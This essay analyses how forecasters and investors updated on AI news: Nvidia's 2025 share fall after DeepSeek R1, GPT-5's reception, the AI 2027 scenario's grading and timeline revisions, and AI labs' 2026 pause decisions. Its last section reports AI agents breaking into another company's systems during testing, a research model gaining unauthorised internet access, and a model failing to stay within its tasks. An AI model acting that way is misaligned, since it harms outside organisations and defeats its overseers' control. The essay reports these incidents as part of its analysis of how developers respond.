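Anyone following AI research had reason to expect much cheaper models. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold each year. Amodei guessed fourfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists another estimate of about threefold.

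GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3. At those rates, the cost of matching GPT-4 should have dropped from $79 million to between $7 million and $12 million, even without cheaper chips. V3 cost a little less than that, and DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4o, a later and better model. By this measure, DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend.

Other comparisons lead to different conclusions. V3 needed about a tenth of the computing that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model less than a year older. A tenfold saving would normally take about two years. Epoch AI says V3's saving was larger than usual because the Llama models lacked many of the techniques in V3. Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said V3's cost was on trend at best, but he gave only a rough figure for Sonnet's cost, and his company competes with DeepSeek.

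Spending on AI chips had risen more than a thousandfold while training became more efficient. An investor who knew all this might have given a model like V3 an 85% chance of appearing by early 2025 if chip demand was going to keep growing, and 90% if it was about to fall. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and her credence in falling demand rises from 15% to 16%. An investor who had never heard of the trend might have put the chances at 10% and 30% respectively, since she would expect cheap training and falling demand to go together. Her ratio is 3, and her credence rises from 15% to 35%, although specialists had known for years most of what she learned from R1.

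Her worry about demand was still reasonable. Nvidia's defenders often cited the Jevons paradox, in which people who use a resource more efficiently find new uses for it and consume more overall. Epoch AI agreed with their conclusion but thought the argument was weak, because the effect often doesn't occur. Better fuel economy in cars, for example, mostly saves fuel. US spending on computing grew to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then declined after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expected AI to be an exception only if it could take over a great deal of human work.

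### Chip sales through 2026

Nvidia's revenue kept rising. The October figures below come from NVIDIA (2025) and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), and the April figures come from Taboga.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | |
| April 2025 | $44 billion | |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 62% |
| April 2026 | $82 billion | 86% |
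| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% |

The first quarter after R1 is weak evidence, because customers had ordered many of those chips earlier. The later quarters are stronger evidence. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft made $410 billion in capital investments in 2025. That total may reach $740 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Use of AI grew even faster than spending. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose about 110-fold between January 2025 and July 2026.

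This contradicts the fear that spending had peaked in January 2025, though it doesn't show how many chips companies would have bought if DeepSeek had never published its methods. By November 2026 shareholders were worried that companies were spending too much. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their spending, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45 billion for the quarter.

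Investors reacted differently in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another model close to the best. Moonshot charged far more for it than DeepSeek had for R1 and did not claim that it had been unusually cheap to train. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, while those of Zhipu AI, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell 35%. Taboga reads this as a response to a new competitor, not to news about chip demand. He also warns that a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran affected prices that week.

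### How small a change could justify the fall

A 17% fall in a share price can result from a modest change of opinion. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, a share price is the average of what the share would be worth in each possible future, weighted by probability. The table shows, for just two possible futures with invented share values, the probabilities investors would have to assign to each to produce Friday's and Monday's prices.

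| Value if chip demand keeps growing | Value if it falls | Chance of a fall, Friday | Chance of a fall, Monday | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 | $40 | 14% | 35% | 3.1 |
| $300 | $30 | 58% | 67% | 1.5 |
| $1,000 | $0 | 86% | 88% | 1.2 |

In the first row, shareholders think growth is nearly certain and need fairly strong evidence to justify Monday's price. The ratio required is about 3, which an investor who didn't know the efficiency trend might have used. In the last row, the price depends on a small chance of enormous profits, and a change of just over two percentage points in that chance is enough. No choice of values brings the ratio below 1.2. The true beliefs of Nvidia's shareholders are unknown, so the size of the fall can't show that they overreacted.

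Anyone defending the sellers still has to show that R1 was evidence of falling demand. Amodei thought R1 clearly wasn't bad for Nvidia and called the fall in its share price "baffling". If cheaper training makes AI companies more ambitious, as he and Epoch AI argued, the price should have risen. The likelihood ratio from the efficiency trend, 1.06, would also be smaller than any row of the table requires.

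### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), described the model as a great leap in intelligence. The name alone had raised expectations. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that GPT-3 was the first useful model in the series and that GPT-4 could do very well on a bar exam. He compares each new release to Groundhog Day, when a groundhog supposedly predicts how much winter remains. Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) noted that the model had taken about two years, longer than many people in the industry had expected.

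On launch day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quoted a researcher who called the model a disappointment relative to expectations. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* describes a mostly disappointed mood on X, where some people moved their AGI dates later and a few talked about the end of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later that month the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", in an article that thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-5*. In the article, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called GPT-5 a "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling (training ever larger models on more data) and said that it hadn't worked. Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face said people had expected something totally new and hadn't got it.

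The disappointment also reached policymakers. Analysts told the Financial Times that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and was focused on selling American chips and models abroad. Thezvi doubts that GPT-5 caused this, because the officials had wanted the same policies for months. He thinks the release only gave them another argument for those policies.

He calls the episode a reverse DeepSeek moment. GPT-5 was only a modest improvement on o3, which OpenAI had released in April, but o3 was itself far better than GPT-4. METR later estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 60 times GPT-4's. People who had waited two years for a model called GPT-5 judged all the progress in that time by the improvement since April. Thezvi quotes a commentator who said OpenAI should have given the name to o3. Many people also tried only the fast default version of GPT-5, not the one that reasons at length,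 and the software that was supposed to choose between them malfunctioned at launch.

### What a modest GPT-5 was evidence for

Marcus treats GPT-5 as a test of scaling. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that scaling had stopped working, and believed that OpenAI had just trained a vastly larger model. She might then put the chance of a modest improvement at 90% if scaling had stopped and 20% if it hadn't. A modest improvement would be 4.5 times as likely if scaling had stopped, so seeing one should raise her estimate to 53%.

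But OpenAI probably hadn't run that test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company could have made another giant model but was short of chips and chose one it could run cheaply. A company whose giant model had failed might offer the same excuse. However, The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 has brought the AI industry*, a sceptical essay, reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's usage limits. Subscribers could send more messages to the reasoning version of GPT-5 than to o3, which suggests a smaller model. If OpenAI was trying to cut costs, the chance of a modest improvement might be 70% even if scaling still works. The ratio then falls to 1.3, and her credence rises only to 24%.

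Anyone who had expected a spectacular GPT-5 still had to revise their forecast somewhat. By conservation of expected evidence, if a spectacular model would have moved a forecaster's AGI date earlier, a modest one had to move it later. Suppose the forecaster gave a spectacular release a 60% chance if AGI was near and a 30% chance if it was far off. A modest release then favours the later date by 70 to 40, or 1.75 to 1. That justifies a noticeable change, but is far too weak to justify concluding that AGI was no longer a risk.

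### The year after GPT-5

Later results went against the idea of a stall. At the end of 2025, the best scores on most benchmarks in AI Digest's survey were close to or above what respondents had forecast around the start of the year, long before GPT-5. METR's estimate for the leading model, though very uncertain, more than tripled between August and February. That month Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, subtitled a talk on the state of the field "It's all changed since November!"

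The sceptics were right about some things. Much of the later improvement seems to have come from reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about whether pre-training had reached its limits. *2025 in AI predictions* also checked a sample of predictions about that year and found that most had overestimated progress, including Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year. The sample isn't representative, because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists. Even so, anyone who had believed the boldest predictions had good reason to lower their expectations in 2025, even without considering GPT-5.

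Some predictions are hard to score even now. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 support this prediction if the required success rate is 50%, but not if it is 80%.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person could have known when making it. In the first row of the share-price table, continued growth in chip demand had an 86% chance at Friday's price and a 65% chance at Monday's. Demand did keep growing, which favours Friday's price by only 86 to 65, or about 1.3 to 1. A later recovery in the share price would not prove the sellers wrong either, because a real risk may not materialise.

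The stronger argument against the investors who sold Nvidia is that the efficiency trend and the history of rising spending were already public that weekend. Amodei and Cantor's analysts both objected within days of the fall, so their criticism didn't depend on hindsight. But being right about Nvidia doesn't make Amodei a reliable forecaster in general. In the same essay, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, which is much harder to predict correctly.

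Outcome bias can also lead us to give too much credit to people who didn't change their minds. Someone who ignored the reception of GPT-5 because he never believes that progress is slowing turned out to be right, but he hadn't weighed any evidence. And thezvi's point about o3 would have been just as sound if AI progress had stalled that autumn.

Investors could have avoided some of this confusion by forecasting a measurable proxy for what they feared. On the day of the fall, *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) identified growth in capital spending as the critical issue for Nvidia's shareholders. An investor who sold could have written down how much she expected the four largest buyers to invest in 2025 and scored that forecast within about a year, regardless of the share price.

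## AI 2027: grading a scenario and moving its dates

A detailed scenario gives forecasters dozens of numbers to check. The best-known one about AI, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that fully automates its programming early in 2027, puts the resulting systems to work on AI research, and has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by about the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Eli Lifland, whom Epoch AI contrasted with Ege Erdil, is one of his co-authors.

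Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that specific claims are less likely to come true than vague ones but give people a definite hypothesis to examine. A story with ten independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of getting them all right. So the AI Futures Project mainly grades the scenario by how fast the world is moving along its path.

### From pace to dates

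The AI Futures Project set out its method in a February 2026 grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the rest of the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

The last step is a single division:

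new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

AI 2027 puts the full automation of coding 21 months after April 2025 and superintelligence 33 months after it. At 65% of that pace, the intervals stretch to 32 and 51 months, which moves the dates to late 2027 and mid-2029. The table shows the same calculation for other paces that the February grading could support.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
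|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

This calculation extends a pace measured over about nine months to the next two to four years. It also uses things people can already measure, such as revenue, to predict things nobody has seen yet, such as AI systems improving their successors. When the AI Futures Project corrected for one known problem, an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, its model put the two events in mid-2028 and mid-2030.

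Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the grading as one method among several, so they didn't simply adopt these dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the adjusted result.

### The February 2026 grades

| Indicator | Scenario | Reality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
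| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | METR's estimates | 1.04 or 0.66 times the pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising from the start | About the scenario's starting level | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

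The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5. The benchmark has faulty tests, though, so even a perfect programmer might not have reached 85%. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months instead of two, a third of the scenario's pace. On computing power, the main doubt was whether any company had completed a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The AI Futures Project guessed that none had, but was very unsure.

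Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up. AI 2027 predicted AI agents that would order food or sort out a spreadsheet but struggle to attract users, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, broadly fit that description. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the real lead at no more than two months.

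Some of these grades mean little. The scenario described companies training models to follow a written specification, which the AI Futures Project admits was already happening when the scenario came out. The scenario also predicted that companies would keep updating models "frequently" after their first training, but a reader objected that it didn't define how often that meant.

### How the grade depends on the grader

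The 65% figure comes from averaging over categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project prefers categories because it thinks the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing. That is a good reason, but using 58% instead of 84% changes the date for automated coding by 11 months and the date for superintelligence by 18 months.

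The problem is even clearer with time horizons. The group had shared an erroneous graph of how AI systems' 80% time horizon might grow in a world like the scenario's. METR's measurements had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the group's April 2025 model. With the formula above, the first figure puts automated coding in December 2027 and the second in December 2026. Correcting a mistaken graph is legitimate, but anyone who had judged the scenario by the original graph would reasonably conclude that progress was slow.

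The choice of curve will matter again at the end of 2026, when the older model's central curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. In the newer model, a curve that the group adjusted by hand to match the scenario reaches about a year. A result of two months would be well ahead of the older model's curve and far behind the adjusted one.

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project thought AI was speeding up research about as much as it had originally assumed for the scenario's beginning, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. If the scenario had the right growth but the wrong starting point, reality is about nine months behind and should stay that far behind. If the pace is low instead, the delay will grow. A fixed nine-month delay puts superintelligence in October 2028, while a 65% pace puts it in July 2029. The group acknowledged in August that pace is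 not a good way to measure the speed-up of research.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this indicator deserved more attention, because by the AI Futures Project's own estimate it stood at only 17% of the prediction. In the critic's view, the overall 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. Someone, apparently one of the scenario's authors, replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is evidence of real-world usefulness, but customers may pay for AI that does little to speed up research at the company selling it.

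### The second grading

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a new grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August. Progress now seemed to be at between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The AI Futures Project calculated that coding would be automated in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 if the true pace was 60%.

The rise from 65% reflects changes to the set of predictions as well as any faster progress. The group dropped several old predictions, including the SWE-bench score for mid-2025, which was one of the scenario's worst misses. It also split the estimate for research speed-up in two, one for publicly available AI and one for models inside the companies. It may have had good reasons for both changes, but a reader can't tell from the two percentages how much of the increase came from new results.

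The largest miss in August was public attention to AI, which grew much less in a survey than the scenario had predicted. Its authors wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader said they were overlooking a bias, because they mostly meet people who care about AI. One author agreed that people who knew nothing else should trust the survey over his impression. He also mentioned an argument for leaving the question out altogether, which is that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That argument is right, but it would have been more convincing before the survey result came in below the scenario's prediction.

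The group thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the mid-2026 section was more of a miss. In the mid-2026 section, China merges its AI projects under state direction, which had apparently not happened. But the scenario also had Chinese models about six months behind the American leader. One version of the August update put the real gap at about seven months and another at about four, and both counted the prediction as roughly correct.

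### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has published dates for several milestones, so comparing the dates requires checking which milestone each one refers to. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the world's best researchers without AI. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

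| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
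| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the reasons for the changes up to January 2026. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. By November 2025 he thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after the group corrected its model and METR's coding trial found a slowdown. He then moved to 2035 because of early results from a new model.

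So Lifland's later dates came partly from evidence about AI and partly from corrections to his model. Such corrections are a good reason to change a forecast, but they aren't evidence about whether AI progress has slowed. Newspaper readers who saw only the new date could easily have thought that progress had slowed.

In the spring, the forecast dates began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to four developments. METR had switched to its new task set, and it had tested new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

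A simple calculation shows how much each change could contribute. Going from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours to three years of work (6,000 hours) takes about 12.3 doublings. That is 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 1.6 doublings, or six months. About three-quarters of the change therefore comes from faster growth, and a quarter from needing less of it. (The group's own model lets doublings speed up over time, and the actual change in Kokotajlo's median was about 18 months.)

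The lower requirement is based on a judgement about what a time horizon means, not on a measurement of how fast time horizons are growing. There is also some risk of counting Opus 4.6 twice, because its high score steepened the trend and its impressive performance made the target seem closer, and both may have largely the same cause.

### Three methods that agreed

By August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had become less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the second, a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially:

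months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. That means 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The first and last columns of the table show how much the answer depends on these guesses.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
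|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required speed-up is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current speed-up is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current speed-up is 1.04 | 45 | Spring 2030 |

The figures of 4 and 3.5 months come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's second coding experiment, which METR thought underestimated the effect. If staff always exaggerate the gain above 1 by the same factor, the doubling time will still be right. But Anthropic's two surveys weren't directly comparable, because the earlier figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of its coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean.

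The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He described the methods as independent and had chosen his numbers without working out what they implied. But the group conceded that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen some results before choosing his numbers for the speed-up method. If a forecaster's expectations influenced all three methods, their agreement may add little evidence.

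In August the group also redefined its dates to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about whether to allow for government intervention and other delays, and some members already left them out. A forecaster who stopped allowing for such delays would publish an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

### The revision of November 2026

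The largest revision followed METR's study of Anthropic, whose internal index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but stressed how uncertain this was.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the two figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The increase above the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%.

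They tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
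| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method is a form of Bayesian updating. The group's model simulates many possible futures, and the forecasters keep only those in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. But even in the fastest version of the model, which uses Kokotajlo's estimates, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance, so the surviving simulations are unusual. A surprise of this size may also mean that the model is wrong, which would make them a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

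METR's estimate could also be wrong. Raising a 4% credence to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 24. METR's statistical interval, which starts at 1.5, might support a ratio that high. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3, and by the same arithmetic AI would then account for a speed-up of only 1.24. The forecasters had never fully trusted their model, so they probably gave a large speed-up more than a 4% chance before reading the report. They also had other evidence, though most of it came from the same company.

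thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought that many people were making revisions they should have made months before, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying openly that their research was speeding up. In his earlier post on METR's report, thezvi noted that six weeks before it came out, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who had believed that figure had much less to learn from METR.

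Naam drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's records of real work, arguing that the gap between those records and AI 2027's projections was widening every month. METR's index mostly leaves out the messy parts of everyday work. Someone who thinks automating research depends on those parts should have changed their forecast less in November than Lifland did.

### Why a date can drift without error

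A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later every year even if the forecaster makes no mistakes, though people often take this as a sign of failure. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, regardless of how long people have waited. The chance that it still hasn't happened after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to a half after 6.6 years. If a year passes without the event, the median is again 6.6 years away, so the predicted date has moved one year later.

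This is consistent with the rule that a Bayesian can't predict the direction of her next revision, because that rule applies to probabilities and averages, not medians. The table counts arrivals in whole years from the start.

| | Median | Mean | Chance within the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.6 years | 10 years | 65% |
| After a year without the event (90% chance) | 7.6 years | 11 years | 61% |
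| If the event happens in the first year (10% chance) | 1 year | 1 year | 100% |

The mean has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving nine years earlier, so its expected change is zero. The expected change in the probability for the ten-year deadline is also zero. But while people are still waiting, they see only the small moves toward later dates, because the large move in the other direction happens when the event arrives.

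Uncertainty about the yearly chance makes the drift faster, because each uneventful year is evidence that the chance is low. A forecaster who thinks yearly chances of 20% and 5% are equally plausible starts with a median date 6.0 years away. If 11 months pass without the event and she learns nothing else, her median date will be about 16 months later than it was at the start.

On Metaculus, the median date for the first "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later in 11 months. If forecasters assumed a constant yearly chance of its arrival, the passage of time would explain 11 of those 16 months but not the other five. Forecasters may have seen disappointing results or read the question's criteria more strictly, or different people may have taken part. But the example above shows that the passage of time could also explain the whole shift. The shift alone is therefore not good evidence that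 AI progress was slower than forecasters had expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays popularised conservation of expected evidence, argues instead that predictable drift shows poor updating, because forecasters who can tell which way their date will move should have moved it already. He is right about probabilities for a fixed deadline, and about a date that predictably moves earlier. The passage of time can't explain a move to an earlier date, because a year without the forecast event pushes the median later.

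Lifland's record before AI 2027 fits Yudkowsky's criticism better than the Metaculus drift does. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, and it then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, the last in April 2025. He wrote in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, which might have justified a larger move at the time. His record alone can't settle whether the criticism is right, because five revisions in the same direction could also come from a run of surprises, especially if the surprises had a common cause.

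Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. With a constant yearly chance, it would have moved about two years later over that period, so he was in effect becoming more optimistic about the speed of progress. His later revisions moved the median much further than waiting alone would have. In April 2025, a constant yearly chance of 20% gives a median of May 2028. Nine months later, the same yearly chance gives February 2029. His actual median was December 2030, which implies a yearly chance of about 13%, so most of that change needed evidence or a better model to justify it.

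### Volatile or impossible to refute

Critics of forecasts like these say that dates are too unstable to use if they change every few months, and that a forecaster who can always move the date can never be wrong.

Newspapers made the first complaint more persuasive than it should have been. In January 2026 several reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project replied that some articles had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the change. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never, her most likely year is 2027 but her median is in 2029. Other articles credited Kokotajlo with a date based on Lifland's estimates, because the group's website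 showed those by default.

The title had encouraged the mistake, however, and the group didn't add a note about the most likely year to the scenario until November 2025. The group also admits that it hadn't displayed its earlier medians prominently.

Even with the right numbers, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about three and a half years later during 2025, and his dates then moved earlier throughout 2026. It is hard to say whether he moved them too much, because the test for excess volatility needs probabilities, not just central dates. Below *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its authors said in advance that the forecast could move in response to revenue, faster growth in time horizons, or better measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers. The November revision followed a related measurement.

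In August a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates had not moved closer together, though one might expect that of two people who share so much evidence. Lifland also found this somewhat concerning. Three months later, after a single report, both chose 2027. The report may have addressed what they had disagreed about, or both may have given it too much weight.

More evidence will not necessarily narrow the forecasts. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that a year of data should on average reduce its uncertainty. But the uncertainty might grow if AGI began to look further away, because the possible dates would be spread over more years.

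Some of the forecasts can be tested, so the charge that they can't be refuted is only partly fair. The scenario contains many dated predictions, and its authors have counted several as failures. The probabilities from November can also be scored soon. If no AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, a forecaster who put the chance at 65% will have a worse Brier score (0.42) than one who put it at 35% (0.12). The milestones are harder to judge. An Automated Coder arrives when a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, and a reader of the April update asked how anyone would know the milestone had been reached.

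The prediction of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is also hard to grade because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. If these companies do slow down and 2027 passes without such a system, the forecasters can fairly say their condition was not met, and nobody will be able to score the prediction.

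## AI developers' release and pause decisions in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland can easily change a forecast date. The companies they write about also have to revise their views as results come in, but meanwhile they must decide whether to train the next model and who may use it, and some of those decisions are hard to undo. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed course several times in 2026, often because one of their own models had done something they hadn't expected.

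### Gradual release and Collingridge's dilemma

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) explains why the company releases a series of increasingly powerful models instead of waiting until it has built AGI. It argues that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience. OpenAI preferred a "tight feedback loop", in which it would release weaker systems, see what happened and adjust. This would give people and governments time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low, and would reduce the number of things the world has only one chance to get right. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the argument as a claim that people can prepare better for superintelligence, technically and politically, if they have concrete AI systems to think about.

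David Collingridge described the main difficulty with such plans in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When few people owned cars, cities could have planned for them differently, but hardly anyone foresaw suburbs where daily life requires a car. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

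Gradual release is an attempt to find out about harms early. It works only if weaker models cause the same kinds of problems as stronger ones and the company can still reverse its decision. OpenAI can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, though this becomes harder as more customers rely on it. A company that lets people download a model, as DeepSeek did with R1, can't take it back. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't specify what evidence would show this.

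A company can also be too cautious. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later called this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees, saying that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already an example of gradual release. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI was too cautious, because OpenAI didn't know this when it decided, and delaying a research model did the company little harm.

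### OpenAI from February to September

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

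| Date in 2026 | Expectation | Observation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A new coding model might be High | OpenAI couldn't be sure | Treat it as High |
| July | Test environments would contain AI agents | Agents broke into another company's systems | Pause some training and extend monitoring |
| 7 August | The best models were High | Early results for a new model, Astra, were much stronger | Pause Astra work that lacked stricter security |
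| 1 September | Astra might be Critical | Further tests supported this | Release it with restricted cyber abilities |
| About 20 September | Stricter security would contain the models | A research model got limited internet access | Pause training again |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra would be the next release | It didn't stay within its tasks reliably enough | Hold it back |

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them one by one. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

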